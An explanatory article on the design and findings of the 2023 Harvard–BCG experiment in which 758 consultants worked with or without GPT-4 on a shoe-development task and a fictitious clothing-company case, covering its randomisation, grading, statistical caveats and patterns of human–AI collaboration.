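# How the 2023 "jagged technological frontier" experiment with GPT-4 and 758 BCG consultants was designed

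## The partners, the participants and the three conditions

In the spring of 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm, took part in a randomised experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to typed requests, known as prompts. The researchers wanted to know how much such a tool helps skilled people with realistic work, and what happens when they use it for work it handles badly. Half of the consultants therefore received tasks chosen to suit GPT-4, and the other half received a task chosen so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

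The researchers use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks that people do better with help from AI, which lie inside the frontier, and tasks that they do worse with it, which lie outside. They call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides. In the product arm, 385 consultants developed a new shoe, a task inside the frontier. In the case arm, 373 other consultants advised Kleding, a fictitious clothing company, on a question outside it.

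Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a Harvard Business School working paper from September 2023 (the 2023 version). *Organization Science* published the revised article under the same title in March 2026 (the 2026 version).

The study's timing explains much of the attention it received. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and companies were trying to work out how to use them. The researchers began in January 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds*, so they were planning the project before GPT-4 was public. Most earlier research on AI at work dealt with systems that make predictions from past data, and the first experiments on language models covered narrower jobs such as writing and programming. Harvard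 Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) says that "almost no rigorous field evidence" existed on how generative AI affected professional performance. The findings describe GPT-4 as it was during the experiment, and later models have long since surpassed it.

### Who did what, and who paid

Six academics and three people from BCG wrote the paper. Karim Lakhani co-founded and chairs the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard Business School, which was the centre of the academic side of the project. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Edward McFowland III also worked there. The other academics were Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf of Warwick Business School and Katherine Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management. François Candelon, Lisa Krayer and Saran Rajendran belonged to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research institute. It has since run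 other experiments on BCG staff, including one in which 480 consultants attempted data-science tasks with AI (BCG, 2024).

In the 2026 version, the authors describe their roles. Dell'Acqua and Lakhani established the collaboration, designed and oversaw the experiment, and led the analysis and writing. Candelon played a key part in starting the collaboration, and he, Krayer and Rajendran secured access to the firm and made it possible to run the study there. McFowland worked on the variables and all the analyses. Mollick contributed to the design and to the training on prompting GPT-4. Lifshitz-Assaf and Kellogg led the qualitative part, which used interviews with participants.

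BCG collected the data and the academics analysed them, although the three BCG authors also "supported selected analyses". BCG Henderson Institute presents the experiment as the firm's own, designed "with input from" the six academics, whereas in the journal article, credit for the design goes first to Dell'Acqua and Lakhani, and then to all nine authors as contributors. Both accounts fit a joint project in which the academics supplied the experimental method and senior BCG staff wrote tasks that resembled their consultants' work.

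Harvard Business School paid for at least part of the research. The 2026 version lists funding from the school's Digital Data Design Institute and its Division of Research and Faculty Development. In the 2023 version, the authors also disclosed that Lakhani, one of the study's two leaders, advised BCG on AI strategy and "learning engagement". BCG itself advises clients on adopting AI.

These ties matter most for the choices made before the results came in. BCG recruited the participants, provided the software, helped to write the tasks and supplied graders for the case arm. Another firm, or academics working alone, might have picked different tasks, and readers have to trust BCG that the records are complete. It is harder to see how the ties could have biased the comparison between people with and without GPT-4, because access to the tool was assigned at random and the graders did not know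 which answers came from people who had used it. BCG also published the unflattering finding that its staff did worse on the Kleding case with GPT-4 than without it.

### From the invitation to the interview

Recruitment began with an email from BCG's global chief executive to the firm's individual-contributor consultants, who do client work without running teams. BCG offered them the chance to spend five hours on an experiment about AI and their own work. To express interest, 852 consultants filled in an enrolment survey, and 758 of them (89%) finished the experiment. Those 758 were about 7% of all BCG consultants at that level.

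According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the survey covered each consultant's office, internal affiliation, time at BCG, gender, native language and education. It also included psychological scales for the "Big Five" personality traits, innovativeness, self-rated creativity and "paradox mindset", which is roughly a person's ease with conflicting demands. A short section covered reading habits, including how well the consultants knew AI characters from fiction.

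The researchers used some of these answers for stratified random assignment. In this procedure, researchers first sort people into groups (strata) that share certain characteristics and then draw lots within each group, so that no condition ends up by bad luck with, say, most of the newcomers. The strata rested on five characteristics:

- gender
- location
- tenure at BCG
- openness to innovation
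- whether the person was a native English speaker

The procedure assigned participants both to the two arms and to the three conditions within each arm. It seems to have produced similar groups. Women made up 27% to 35% of each group, and people with a year or less at BCG made up 50% to 56%. None of the differences between conditions in the five characteristics was statistically significant at the 5% level.

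A few weeks after enrolling, each participant received a link to the main session, which they had to complete within a five-week window in May and June. The session opened with another survey, which included questions on how often the person used ChatGPT and how far AI could automate their job. Everyone then did an assessment task without AI, followed by the experimental task under their assigned condition. The two tasks were similar within each arm. One arm worked on a new drink and then the new shoe, while the other worked on Kleding's sales channels and then its brands. Participants in both arms had two hours in total for the two tasks, and the session ended with a closing survey.

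The last phase consisted of interviews. In *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post about the study in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick mentions "hundreds of interviews" across the whole project. Separate papers used some of this material. MIT Sloan reports on one by Kellogg and her co-researchers, which used interviews with 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023 to examine whether juniors can teach their seniors to use generative AI.

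### Why the design has both a random draw and a baseline

In an ordinary office, keen and confident people tend to take up a new tool first, so comparing users with non-users mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of those traits. Random assignment prevents this. With more than a hundred people in each condition, the groups should be alike on average in every trait, including those no survey measures, so a later difference in their work can be attributed to the condition.

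The assessment task does other jobs. Groups drawn by lot still differ a little, and a score from before the treatment lets the researchers adjust for that. In simplified form, most of their estimates come from an equation like this:

outcome = a + b₁ × (GPT + overview) + b₂ × (GPT-only) + c × (assessment score) + other characteristics + error

Each of the two condition terms equals 1 for people in that condition and 0 for everyone else. If the equation contains only these two terms, a is the average of the group without AI, and b₁ and b₂ are the differences between that average and the averages of the two GPT-4 groups. Adding the assessment score removes some of the variation between people that is unrelated to GPT-4. If the random assignment was sound, adding the score should barely change b₁ and b₂. In the 2026 version, it barely changes them for the two main outcomes, quality in the product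 arm and correct answers in the case arm.

The baseline also let the researchers examine who gained most, because they could split participants into a stronger and a weaker half based on their unaided work rather than their self-reported skill. This works only if the first task measures something relevant to the second, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that assessment scores predicted performance on the experimental task.

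In both versions of the paper, participants were randomly assigned to the three conditions after the assessment task, while in BCG's description they were sorted before either task. The order would matter if people who already knew their condition had put more or less effort into the assessment. The accounts agree that nobody had GPT-4 during the assessment.

### Control, GPT-only and GPT + overview

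The three conditions were the same in both arms, and the groups were of similar size.

| Condition | Help during the experimental task | Product arm | Case arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT + overview | GPT-4, after a short course on prompting it | 126 | 125 |
| GPT-only | GPT-4, no course | 129 | 119 |
| Control | No AI | 130 | 129 |
| Total | | 385 | 373 |

Altogether, 499 participants had GPT-4 and 259 did not. Those with GPT-4 used a custom platform that felt much like ChatGPT, rather than OpenAI's public ChatGPT site. The platform connected to GPT-4 through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply.

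The platform gave everyone in both arms the same model, GPT-4 as it was available at the end of April 2023. The researchers left its settings at their defaults, including the system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user types anything, and the temperature, which governs how much chance enters into its choice of words. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that there was "no special fine-tuning or prompting", and anyone could use the same model free through Microsoft's Bing or for $20 a month from OpenAI. The experiment therefore tested an off-the-shelf product, and a version adapted to consulting or given access to BCG's own documents might have performed differently.

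The platform also logged every prompt and reply. According to MIT Sloan's account of later work on the 244 consultants in the case arm who had GPT-4, the log was time-stamped. The researchers could therefore read the exchanges instead of asking consultants how they had used the tool, as most studies of AI at work have to do. They could also compare GPT-4's text with what each consultant handed in.

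Only the GPT + overview group took a short course. The paper describes it briefly, as videos and documents that explained and illustrated good ways of using the tool. BCG's own article, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, describes it more fully. The course took about 30 minutes and followed a "tell, show, and do" pattern. Participants heard about good practice in using GPT-4, saw it applied to a sample task, and then used GPT-4 themselves on the assessment task they had just completed by hand.

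In the last step of the overview, just before the experimental task, participants practised with GPT-4 on a very similar problem and saw how its answer compared with their own. A difference between GPT + overview and GPT-only could therefore come from the advice, the practice or the confidence that either one gave, and the design cannot separate these.

The overview also differed between the two arms, because BCG fitted it to the task ahead. In the case arm, it covered the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving and included an example of its reasoning going wrong and a warning against relying on it heavily. The comparison between the two GPT-4 groups within each arm is still fair. But if the overview helped in one arm and hurt in the other, the difference in its content could be a cause, as well as the difference in task. The warning also matters for the case arm's results, because it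 gave the consultants who heard it an explicit reason to distrust GPT-4's answer.

Participants with access to GPT-4 did not have to use it, but nearly all did. According to the 2026 version, 97.6% of them used it at least once during the experimental task, while BCG reports 99%. Comparing the groups measures the effect of having access to GPT-4, which is close to the effect of using it because so few people abstained. However, "at least once" could mean anything from asking one question to having GPT-4 write the whole answer.

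### Incentives, and how far the findings reach

Busy consultants might put little effort into five hours of made-up tasks, so BCG tied the experiment to their careers. Everyone who made an honest effort received an "office contribution" recognition, which counts towards the annual bonus. The top 20% also earned a mention to their managers. According to the 2026 version of the paper, the bottom 5% lost the basic recognition, and according to the earlier version, the top 5% received a small gift. These stakes are higher than in most laboratory studies, which makes it less likely that consultants accepted wrong answers from GPT-4 simply because they did not care.

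Participants were rewarded for good work, with nothing extra for finishing early. A senior head of office at BCG confirmed to the researchers that the firm evaluates its consultants the same way, disregarding the hours they spent as long as they deliver on time. The researchers therefore limit their claims to settings where quality within a deadline matters more than speed. They expect the effects could be quite different in a call centre or in piecework.

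The participants were also volunteers who had answered an invitation to test AI. Random assignment makes the three conditions comparable with one another, but it does not make these 758 people typical of the 93% of their peers who did not take part. The volunteers may well have been more curious about the technology. The 2026 version of the paper adds a related caution about workplaces where individuals choose whether to use AI. Early adopters there are more often men and more confident with technology, so the gains may be spread less evenly than in an experiment that assigns the tool at random.

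Most of the volunteers were early in their careers. According to BCG, they had up to four years of work experience on average, and about half had been with the firm for a year or less. The authors acknowledge that results might differ for experienced managers. Veterans might spot a bad recommendation more readily or use GPT-4 less, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against either possibility.

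BCG hires around 1% of applicants, so even its weaker performers are strong by most standards. Candelon told VentureBeat that the consultants' skills were too alike for the study to suggest that BCG could start hiring people with almost no training in consulting. The researchers still argue that the findings apply beyond consulting. They compared management consulting with other graduate occupations in a US government database and found that consultants' mix of activities is much like that of other knowledge workers. This supports extending the findings to similar kinds of work, but it gives less reason to expect the same results from people with a wider range of ability, or from people with no bonus at stake.

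## The product arm: developing a new shoe

In the product arm, each participant played an employee in a company's new-products unit who had to present an idea at the next managers' meeting. The assessment task was about a new drink, lasted 30 minutes and had five questions. Participants listed at least ten ideas for drinks in underserved markets, chose the best one and explained why, described a prototype in three or four sentences, set out the steps to launch it, and picked a name from at least four candidates.

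The experimental task was set at a footwear company, lasted 90 minutes and had 18 questions. The first five repeated the earlier drink questions with a shoe in place of the drink. Participants then divided footwear customers into groups, chose the most important group, wrote slogans and proposed ways to test them. They also wrote a 500-word memo to their boss, planned a focus group, listed competitors and drafted publicity. Finally, they outlined a 2,500-word article in the style of *Harvard Business Review*, guiding others in the industry through the whole process.

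The researchers sorted the questions into four types:

- creativity, such as proposing ten ideas for a shoe for an underserved market or sport
- analytical thinking, such as segmenting the footwear market by users
- writing, such as drafting marketing copy for a press release
- persuasion, such as an inspirational memo telling employees why the shoe would beat its competitors

Before the experiment, the researchers ran pretests and revised the tasks several times. The 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* counts a task as inside the frontier if AI could produce useful, high-quality answers to it from straightforward prompts. The results therefore show how much GPT-4 helped with work the researchers already knew it did well, not its effect on consulting as a whole.

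An executive at a leading global footwear company checked the task for realism and found that it matched the company's own development process almost exactly. The researchers left out only one step, working out how the new shoe would fit with existing products, because the company in the task was fictional.

### The clock and the graders

Participants had to stay on the shoe task for the full 90 minutes, so nobody could finish early by giving worse answers. The researchers measured speed by how long each person took to reach question 18, the article outline. They made that question especially long so that fast workers would still have something to do.

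Ten MBA students from a top business school graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each came from. Three of them independently graded each answer, using a rubric for the type of question. On the creativity rubric, for example, a 3 or 4 meant some original thought that mostly built on existing ideas, and a 5 or 6 meant that some ideas were clearly novel. Some graders were much harsher than others, with average grades ranging from 4.0 to 7.1. Because they graded blind, these differences should add noise without favouring any condition.

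The researchers averaged the three grades for each answer, then averaged those results across questions to get one quality score per person. Unanswered questions received no grade, so leaving one blank lowered a person's completion rate but not their quality score.

GPT-4 also graded the answers, as a check on the students' grading. The researchers told it to mark like a harsh but fair writing professor, but it gave the control group an average of 7.1, compared with 4.4 from the students.

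### More answers, in less time, with higher grades

Both groups with GPT-4 did better than the control group on all three measures.

| Measure | Control | GPT-only | GPT + overview | Average change with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% | 12.2% more |
| Time to reach question 18 | 5,023 seconds | 3,635 seconds | 3,894 seconds | 25.1% less |
| Quality (human graders, 1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 | about 32% higher |

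The 12.2% gain in completion is relative to the control group, which completed 82.4% of the questions. The two GPT-4 groups completed 9.0 and 11.1 percentage points more, an average of about 10 points, which is 12.2% of 82.4. On an 18-question task, that average is slightly less than two extra answers per person.

The control group took about 84 minutes on average to reach question 18, the article outline, which left only six minutes for it. The GPT-only group reached it in 61 minutes (1,388 seconds, or 27.6%, sooner) and the GPT + overview group in 65 minutes (1,129 seconds, or 22.5%, sooner). The extra time could explain some of the GPT-4 groups' advantage on that question, but it cannot explain the overall result, because the researchers found consistent gains on every question.

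Quality scores were 1.31 points (29.9%) higher in the GPT-only group and 1.48 points (33.9%) higher in the GPT + overview group than the control average of 4.375. The average gain was about 32%. These gains are large compared with the variation among people working without AI, who typically scored within half a point of their group's average.

The gains in points are safer to quote than the percentages, however. As the user-experience site UX Tigers points out, a 1–10 rating is not a ratio scale, so a 6 does not mean work twice as good as a 3. When GPT-4 graded the work, the gains were 1.22 and 1.35 points, close to those from the human graders, but they came to only 17% and 19% because GPT-4 graded the control group more generously than the human graders did.

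The overview made a much smaller difference than GPT-4 itself. The GPT + overview group scored 0.18 points higher on quality than the GPT-only group. If the overview had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). The GPT + overview group also completed two percentage points more of the task (p = 0.28) but took about four minutes longer to reach question 18 (p = 0.14). Neither difference was statistically significant.

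### Could polished prose have fooled the graders?

GPT-4 writes fluent, well-organised text, so a grader with many answers to read might reward the presentation and overlook weak ideas. The researchers tested for this in several ways.

The researchers first checked the answers for spelling and grammar errors. A grammar checker found none in about 73% of the answers from people with GPT-4 and in about half of those from the control group. Adjusting for the number and rate of such errors hardly changed the estimated gains, so better spelling and grammar do not explain the higher grades, although clear structure and a confident tone still could.

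The researchers then had five students of product or industrial design, all with experience in footwear, rate the creativity of the ideas from the first shoe question. Four students rated each idea. The raters saw the ideas one at a time in random order, were told to ignore grammar and spelling, and did not know that AI had played any part. Compared with the control group's ideas, those from the GPT-only group scored 11.7% higher and those from the GPT + overview group scored 14% higher.

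This test rules out longer or better-arranged lists as the only reason GPT-4 users scored higher. It also resolves the concern that business students cannot judge shoes. The gain was less than half as large as in the main grading, so presentation may have contributed to the gain there. But the two figures measure different things, since the main score also covers analysis, writing and persuasion.

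In the other regrading, three of these design experts graded the answers to all 18 questions, with two of them grading nearly every answer. They also worked blind and had no time limit. The gains were about 36% for GPT-only and 39% for GPT + overview, slightly larger than under the business students' grades. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to the students rushing or not knowing about footwear.

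According to the 2026 version, the agreement between different kinds of grader is strong evidence against the idea that AI text systematically fooled them. It is good evidence, but the design experts read the same fluent prose as the business students and may like it too. A firmer test would use an outcome that does not depend on a reader's impression, such as whether customers would buy the shoe. The study has no such measure for the product arm.

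### Did weaker consultants gain more?

One of the most widely repeated findings is that weaker consultants gained most from GPT-4. In the 2023 version, the researchers split the consultants who had GPT-4 into a lower and an upper half by their scores on the drink task, then compared each half's drink score with its shoe score. The lower half improved by 43% and the upper half by 17%, which the researchers took as a sign that GPT-4 narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers. In the published article, they still conclude that the lower half gained most but no longer give the percentages. Harvard Business School now puts them at 31% and 11%.

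These figures compare unaided work on one task with aided work on another, so they do not isolate the effect of GPT-4. UX Tigers gives the shoe-task averages in the 2023 chart as 5.79 for the lower half and 6.09 for the upper half. The percentages then imply drink-task averages of about 4.05 and 5.21, or roughly 4.6 overall. But the control group in the same version averaged only 4.1 on the shoe task. If the groups were alike at the start, as random assignment should ensure, people without AI scored about half a point lower on shoes than on drinks. The shoe task was apparently harder, or the graders were stricter with it.

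The averages near 6 also show that the 43% and 17% come from human grades. They are close to what human graders gave GPT-4 users in that version (about 5.7) and far from what GPT-4 gave the same users (about 8.5).

A more serious difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually high or low scores to land closer to the average next time. It occurs because any single score reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose everyone has the same ability, worth a score of 5, and luck adds or subtracts one point on each task. On the drink task, half of the people score 4 and the other half score 6. Luck on the shoe task is independent of luck on the drink task, so without help both halves would average 5. If GPT-4 adds one point to everybody's score, both halves average 6 on the shoe task. The half that first scored 4 then appears to have gained 50% and the half that first scored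 6 appears to have gained nothing, even though GPT-4 helped everyone equally.

The example exaggerates, since real consultants do differ in skill, but drink scores do seem to have been only a rough guide to ability on the shoe task. In the 2026 version, among people in the same condition, one extra point on the drink task was associated with only 0.17 more points on the shoe task. Luck in the drink scores could explain this weak link, but so could GPT-4 lifting everyone who used it to a similar level. Two-thirds of the people in the estimate had GPT-4, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

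Researchers could settle the question by splitting the control group by drink score in the same way, then comparing shoe scores with and without GPT-4 within each half. Luck on the drink task would affect both sides of each comparison equally, so a wider gap between users and non-users in the lower half would mean that GPT-4 had helped weaker consultants more. The charts in both versions of the paper show only people who had GPT-4.

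Results from other settings are also mixed. The researchers cite a study of customer support in which AI mainly helped less skilled workers, and another of small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya in which the stronger performers benefited and the weaker ones tended to do worse. The shoe data support the conclusion that both halves of this elite group produced better work with GPT-4 than would be expected without it, but how much more the lower half gained is uncertain.

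### Copying, and ideas that resemble one another

The researchers used the platform's logs to measure how much of GPT-4's text ended up in the submitted answers. In the 2023 version, they call this "retainment" and define it as:

retainment(a) = 1 − RDL(a, r*) / max{length(a), length(r*)}

Here a is the submitted answer and r* is the GPT-4 reply from that person's session that most resembles it. RDL, the restricted Damerau–Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, where each edit deletes, inserts or replaces a character, or swaps two neighbouring ones. A score of 1 means the person submitted a reply unchanged, and 0 means they changed every character. If someone took a 1,000-character reply and replaced 130 characters, the score would be 0.87.

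That was also the most common value when the researchers averaged each person's scores, so most participants were submitting GPT-4's text with light edits. If anything, the measure understates copying, because it compares each answer with a single reply and misses answers combined from several. It does not show how much thought went into the text. Someone who pasted in the first reply could have the same score as someone who spent ten minutes steering GPT-4 towards a better one.

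People who had taken the overview copied more. They may have learned to get better replies, or they may have come to trust GPT-4 more. Higher retainment also went with higher quality. The fitted quality score is 7.55 at no retainment and 1.21 points higher at full retainment. This might suggest that consultants did best when they changed GPT-4's text least.

But those numbers match GPT-4's grades, not the human graders'. At a retainment of 0.87, the line gives a quality score of about 8.6. GPT-4 gave people who had used it an average of about 8.5, while the human graders gave the same people about 5.7. So the finding seems to be that GPT-4 gave higher grades to answers closer to its own wording, which is weak evidence that editing made the work worse. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how much people copied, so those who copied heavily may have differed in other ways.

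GPT-4 also made participants' ideas more alike. To measure this, the researchers used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a piece of text into a list of 512 numbers representing its meaning. Ideas with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. The researchers compared each person's shoe ideas with those of everyone else in the same condition, and found more overlap among people with GPT-4 than in the control group. They also asked ChatGPT the question in 100 separate sessions with no human involvement, and those ideas were the most alike.

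This similarity is a problem for a company collecting suggestions from many employees, since a hundred good lists are worth less if they contain the same few ideas. But the analysis covers average similarity, and a company usually develops only its best idea. The researchers note that the best ideas might not follow the same pattern.

### Would a better model have raised the quality further?

The BCG experiment used only one model, so it cannot show how the gains change as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) examined this with 13 language models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online, completed short professional tasks either without AI or with one of the models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7.

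On tasks that involved analysis and writing but no outside software, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people using any of the models averaged 4.34. When Merali graded the models' output on its own, scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and the best models averaged more than 6. Yet people using the models scored around 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved on the output of the weaker models but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone. Better models did save time, by about 8% for each year of progress.

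Merali concludes that users limit how good the output can be. The payment scheme may have contributed, because participants earned a fixed fee per task, plus a bonus for a grade of 5 or more, and could move on as soon as they finished. That gave them a reason to use a better model to save time rather than improve their work, although the average grade was 4.35, so many were still missing the bonus. BCG's consultants had to stay for the full 90 minutes and competed for recognition based on quality, so a stronger model might have improved their work more.

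The product arm has no human grades for GPT-4's unaided answers to the shoe questions, so there is no way to tell whether the consultants improved on its text or made it worse. Merali's results suggest that the 32% gain would not necessarily grow with each new model.

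## The case arm: advising a fictitious clothing company

The 373 consultants in the case arm wrote to Harold Van Muylders, the fictitious chief executive of Kleding. In the assessment task, he wanted to know which sales channel to focus on to increase profit: Kleding's own stores, its franchised stores or its online shop. In the experimental task, he wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids.

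Both tasks came with notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. Participants had up to 60 minutes per task and wrote a note of 500 to 750 words for each. Each time, they had to choose one channel or brand, support the choice with data or quotations, and suggest "innovative and tactical actions" for improving it. Unlike the consultants in the product arm, they could move on as soon as they finished.

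Only part of this work, the choice of brand, lay outside the frontier. That choice had one right answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. But the note also had to persuade the chief executive, and the 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* places that part inside the frontier. GPT-4 could therefore improve a consultant's writing while misleading them about the brand.

### How the researchers built the trap

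The researchers anonymized and adapted an existing business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews, where applicants work through a client's problem. The case included a spreadsheet and a file of interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but details in the interviews reversed the conclusion it suggested. GPT-4 gave the interviews too little weight and chose the wrong brand, even when the prompt included the instructions, the figures and the interviews.

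The researchers needed several rounds of pretests to reach that point. In the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, they say GPT-4 was so capable that they struggled to design a task on which skilled professionals would consistently beat it. According to BCG, participants could solve even the final case by prompting GPT-4 to "think through" the problem more carefully, or they could use their own judgement.

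The 2023 version reprints the instructions but not the interviews or the spreadsheet, and it does not identify the right brand. Stephen Downes, a writer on education technology, commented on later research that used the same case and doubted that the case has a single correct answer. The control group's results are some evidence that it does, since 84.5% chose the brand the researchers counted as right and guessing among the three brands would produce about 33%. But everyone in the group worked for BCG, and experts trained elsewhere might read the case evidence differently.

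### Fewer right answers, in less time

Consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand less often, but they finished sooner and wrote notes that graders found more coherent.

| Measure | Control | GPT-only | GPT + overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37 min 40 s | 30 min 53 s | 26 min 11 s |
| Coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

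BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong, and GPT-4's own marks matched theirs in more than 97% of cases. The percentages in the table correspond to 109 of 129 people in the control group, 84 of 119 in the GPT-only group and 75 of 125 in the GPT + overview group. Differences this large between either GPT-4 group and the control group would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002 or less).

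Accounts of this loss use different numbers. The two GPT-4 groups averaged 65.3% correct, 19.2 percentage points below the control group's 84.5%. BCG reports that people using GPT-4 did 23% worse, which is the same gap divided by the control group's result (19.2 ÷ 84.5 = 0.227). The abstract of the 2026 version says they were "19% less likely" to be right. That wording is loose, because read literally it would put them at about 68%. The article's main text correctly gives 19 percentage points. The change looks larger when measured by errors, because the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 15% to 35%.

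Across the three conditions, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were also about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than longer-serving colleagues, a gap close to the 14-point loss in the GPT-only group. Doing well without AI did not protect consultants from GPT-4's mistake. BCG reports a 17% loss even among those who had done best on the assessment task.

The GPT-only group finished 18% sooner than the control group, and the GPT + overview group finished 30% sooner. Part of the GPT-only group's lead reflects a difference in speed that existed before anyone had GPT-4. When the researchers adjusted for how long people had spent on the assessment task, the time saved fell to about 12% for GPT-only but stayed at 30% for GPT + overview. On average, people in every group left more than 20 of their 60 minutes unused, so most people who accepted a wrong answer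 probably had time to check it.

### Wrong answers that read well

Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment graded each note for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. The researchers did not tell them which brand was right. The GPT-only group scored 17.9% higher than the control group, and the GPT + overview group scored 25.1% higher than the control group.

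GPT-4 raised scores even among people who chose the wrong brand. Their notes averaged 5.3 without it, and the researchers estimate that it added 1.4 to 1.8 points, bringing them to about 7. Notes that recommended the right brand but were written without GPT-4 averaged just under 6. A manager who judged the notes by how well they read would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

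The estimate for wrong answers is less reliable than the overall gain. Only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, compared with 85 people who had GPT-4. Many of the 85 would probably have chosen correctly without GPT-4, so they may have been better consultants and writers to begin with than the 20 who chose wrongly on their own. The overall gain does not have this problem because it compares everyone in the randomly assigned groups.

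### Why didn't the overview help?

The overview warned against relying heavily on GPT-4, but participants who received it were right less often (60.0%) than those who had GPT-4 without the overview (70.6%).

That gap could be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.082, or 0.088 to 0.095 after adjustments, which misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1 point in the overview's favour to 22 points against it. The evidence that the warning failed to remove the harm is much stronger, because the GPT + overview group did 24.5 points worse than the control group. The overview also seems to have changed how people worked, since those who took it finished nearly five minutes sooner than the GPT-only group (p = 0.022).

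BCG suggests overconfidence as a possible explanation: people who had just received training may have overestimated their ability to use GPT-4. Other explanations fit the results equally well:

- The practice session may have increased trust in GPT-4 itself. Participants had just used it on the sales-channel task, and a plausible answer there could have outweighed a general warning.
- Learning to write better prompts may have encouraged people to hand over more of the analysis.
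- The course took about half an hour, so participants may have been more tired, or keener to finish, by the time they reached the brands.

A possible explanation comes from the product arm, where people who had taken the overview copied more of GPT-4's text. Copying did little harm in the shoe task because that text was usually good. If the overview also led people to copy more in the case arm, more of them would have submitted the wrong brand.

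To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give some people only the warning and others only the practice.

### Was the harm built into the task?

The researchers revised the case until GPT-4 got it wrong, but this did not guarantee that consultants with GPT-4 would do worse. Consultants could reject its first answer, question it or never ask for it, and the control group shows that most of them could have solved the case alone. About 84.5% of those with GPT-4 should have chosen the right brand if they had all ignored it, and none would have if they had all copied a wrong first answer. The actual figure was about 65%, which is a measure of how far consultants relied on GPT-4 when they should not have.

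BCG's 23% means that almost one in four of the people who would have been right on their own were wrong with GPT-4. This is a net figure, because GPT-4 may also have helped a few people who would otherwise have been wrong.

BCG thinks GPT-4's persuasive writing contributed to the result. Many participants said afterwards that they found its reasons very convincing. BCG points out that GPT-4 produced the recommendation first and the reasons second, so the reasons were not the basis for the choice.

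The objection has more force against broader conclusions. A single case cannot show how often consultants meet problems of this kind, which the 2026 version describes as an inherent limitation. The size of the loss also depends on this particular mistake, since consultants might have caught a more obvious one more often. Averaging these results with those from the product arm therefore wouldn't give a valid estimate of GPT-4's overall effect on consulting.

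No one appears to have published a rerun of the Kleding case with a later model. The 2026 version says that a task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. A current model may well choose the right brand at the first attempt. The case could then no longer be used to test how people respond to a wrong answer from the model, but that would not show whether people have become better at noticing when a model is wrong.

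### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The researchers also used the platform's logs to examine how the 244 people with GPT-4 had worked with it. In the 2023 version, they describe two patterns among those who used it successfully. "Centaurs", named after the half-human, half-horse creatures of myth, did some parts of the work themselves and gave others to GPT-4. "Cyborgs", named after the human-machine hybrids of science fiction, worked with GPT-4 on almost every step.

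One centaur analysed the data, chose Kleding Man and then had GPT-4 draft the memo from the supporting facts. The paper does not say whether Kleding Man was the right choice. One cyborg had GPT-4 edit its earlier reply and then told it to answer as a consultant would. Other cyborgs broke the problem into steps for GPT-4, asked it to explain its logic or pointed out contradictions. The researchers noted that the same person might act as a centaur on one part of a task and a cyborg on another. They had not yet worked out how either pattern affected performance.

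In *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a working paper dated December 2025, Steven Randazzo, a doctoral student at Warwick Business School, and six of the original authors classified all 244 people and added a third group, the self-automators, who handed nearly the whole task to GPT-4. They separated the groups by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it.

| Group | Share of users | Who decided what to do | Who decided how to do it |
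|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | The consultant | Largely GPT-4 |
| Centaurs | 14% | The consultant | The consultant |
| Self-automators | 27% | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* gives examples from the paper. One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then calculated it in Excel. Self-automators typically copied all the data into a single prompt, and 44% of them submitted the reply unchanged. This group was about 12% of everyone who had GPT-4, so copying can explain only part of the harm.

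Centaurs chose the right brand most often, according to Dylan Walsh's MIT Sloan article *3 ways to use AI*. Their notes were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. The centaurs' greater accuracy makes sense if relying on GPT-4's analysis caused the harm, since they did most of the analysis themselves and so worked most like the control group.

But people chose their own way of working, so the comparison does not show that anyone would improve by becoming a centaur. Better analysts, or people who already distrusted GPT-4, may have been more likely to work as centaurs. Only about 34 people did, so a few different answers would noticeably change their success rate.

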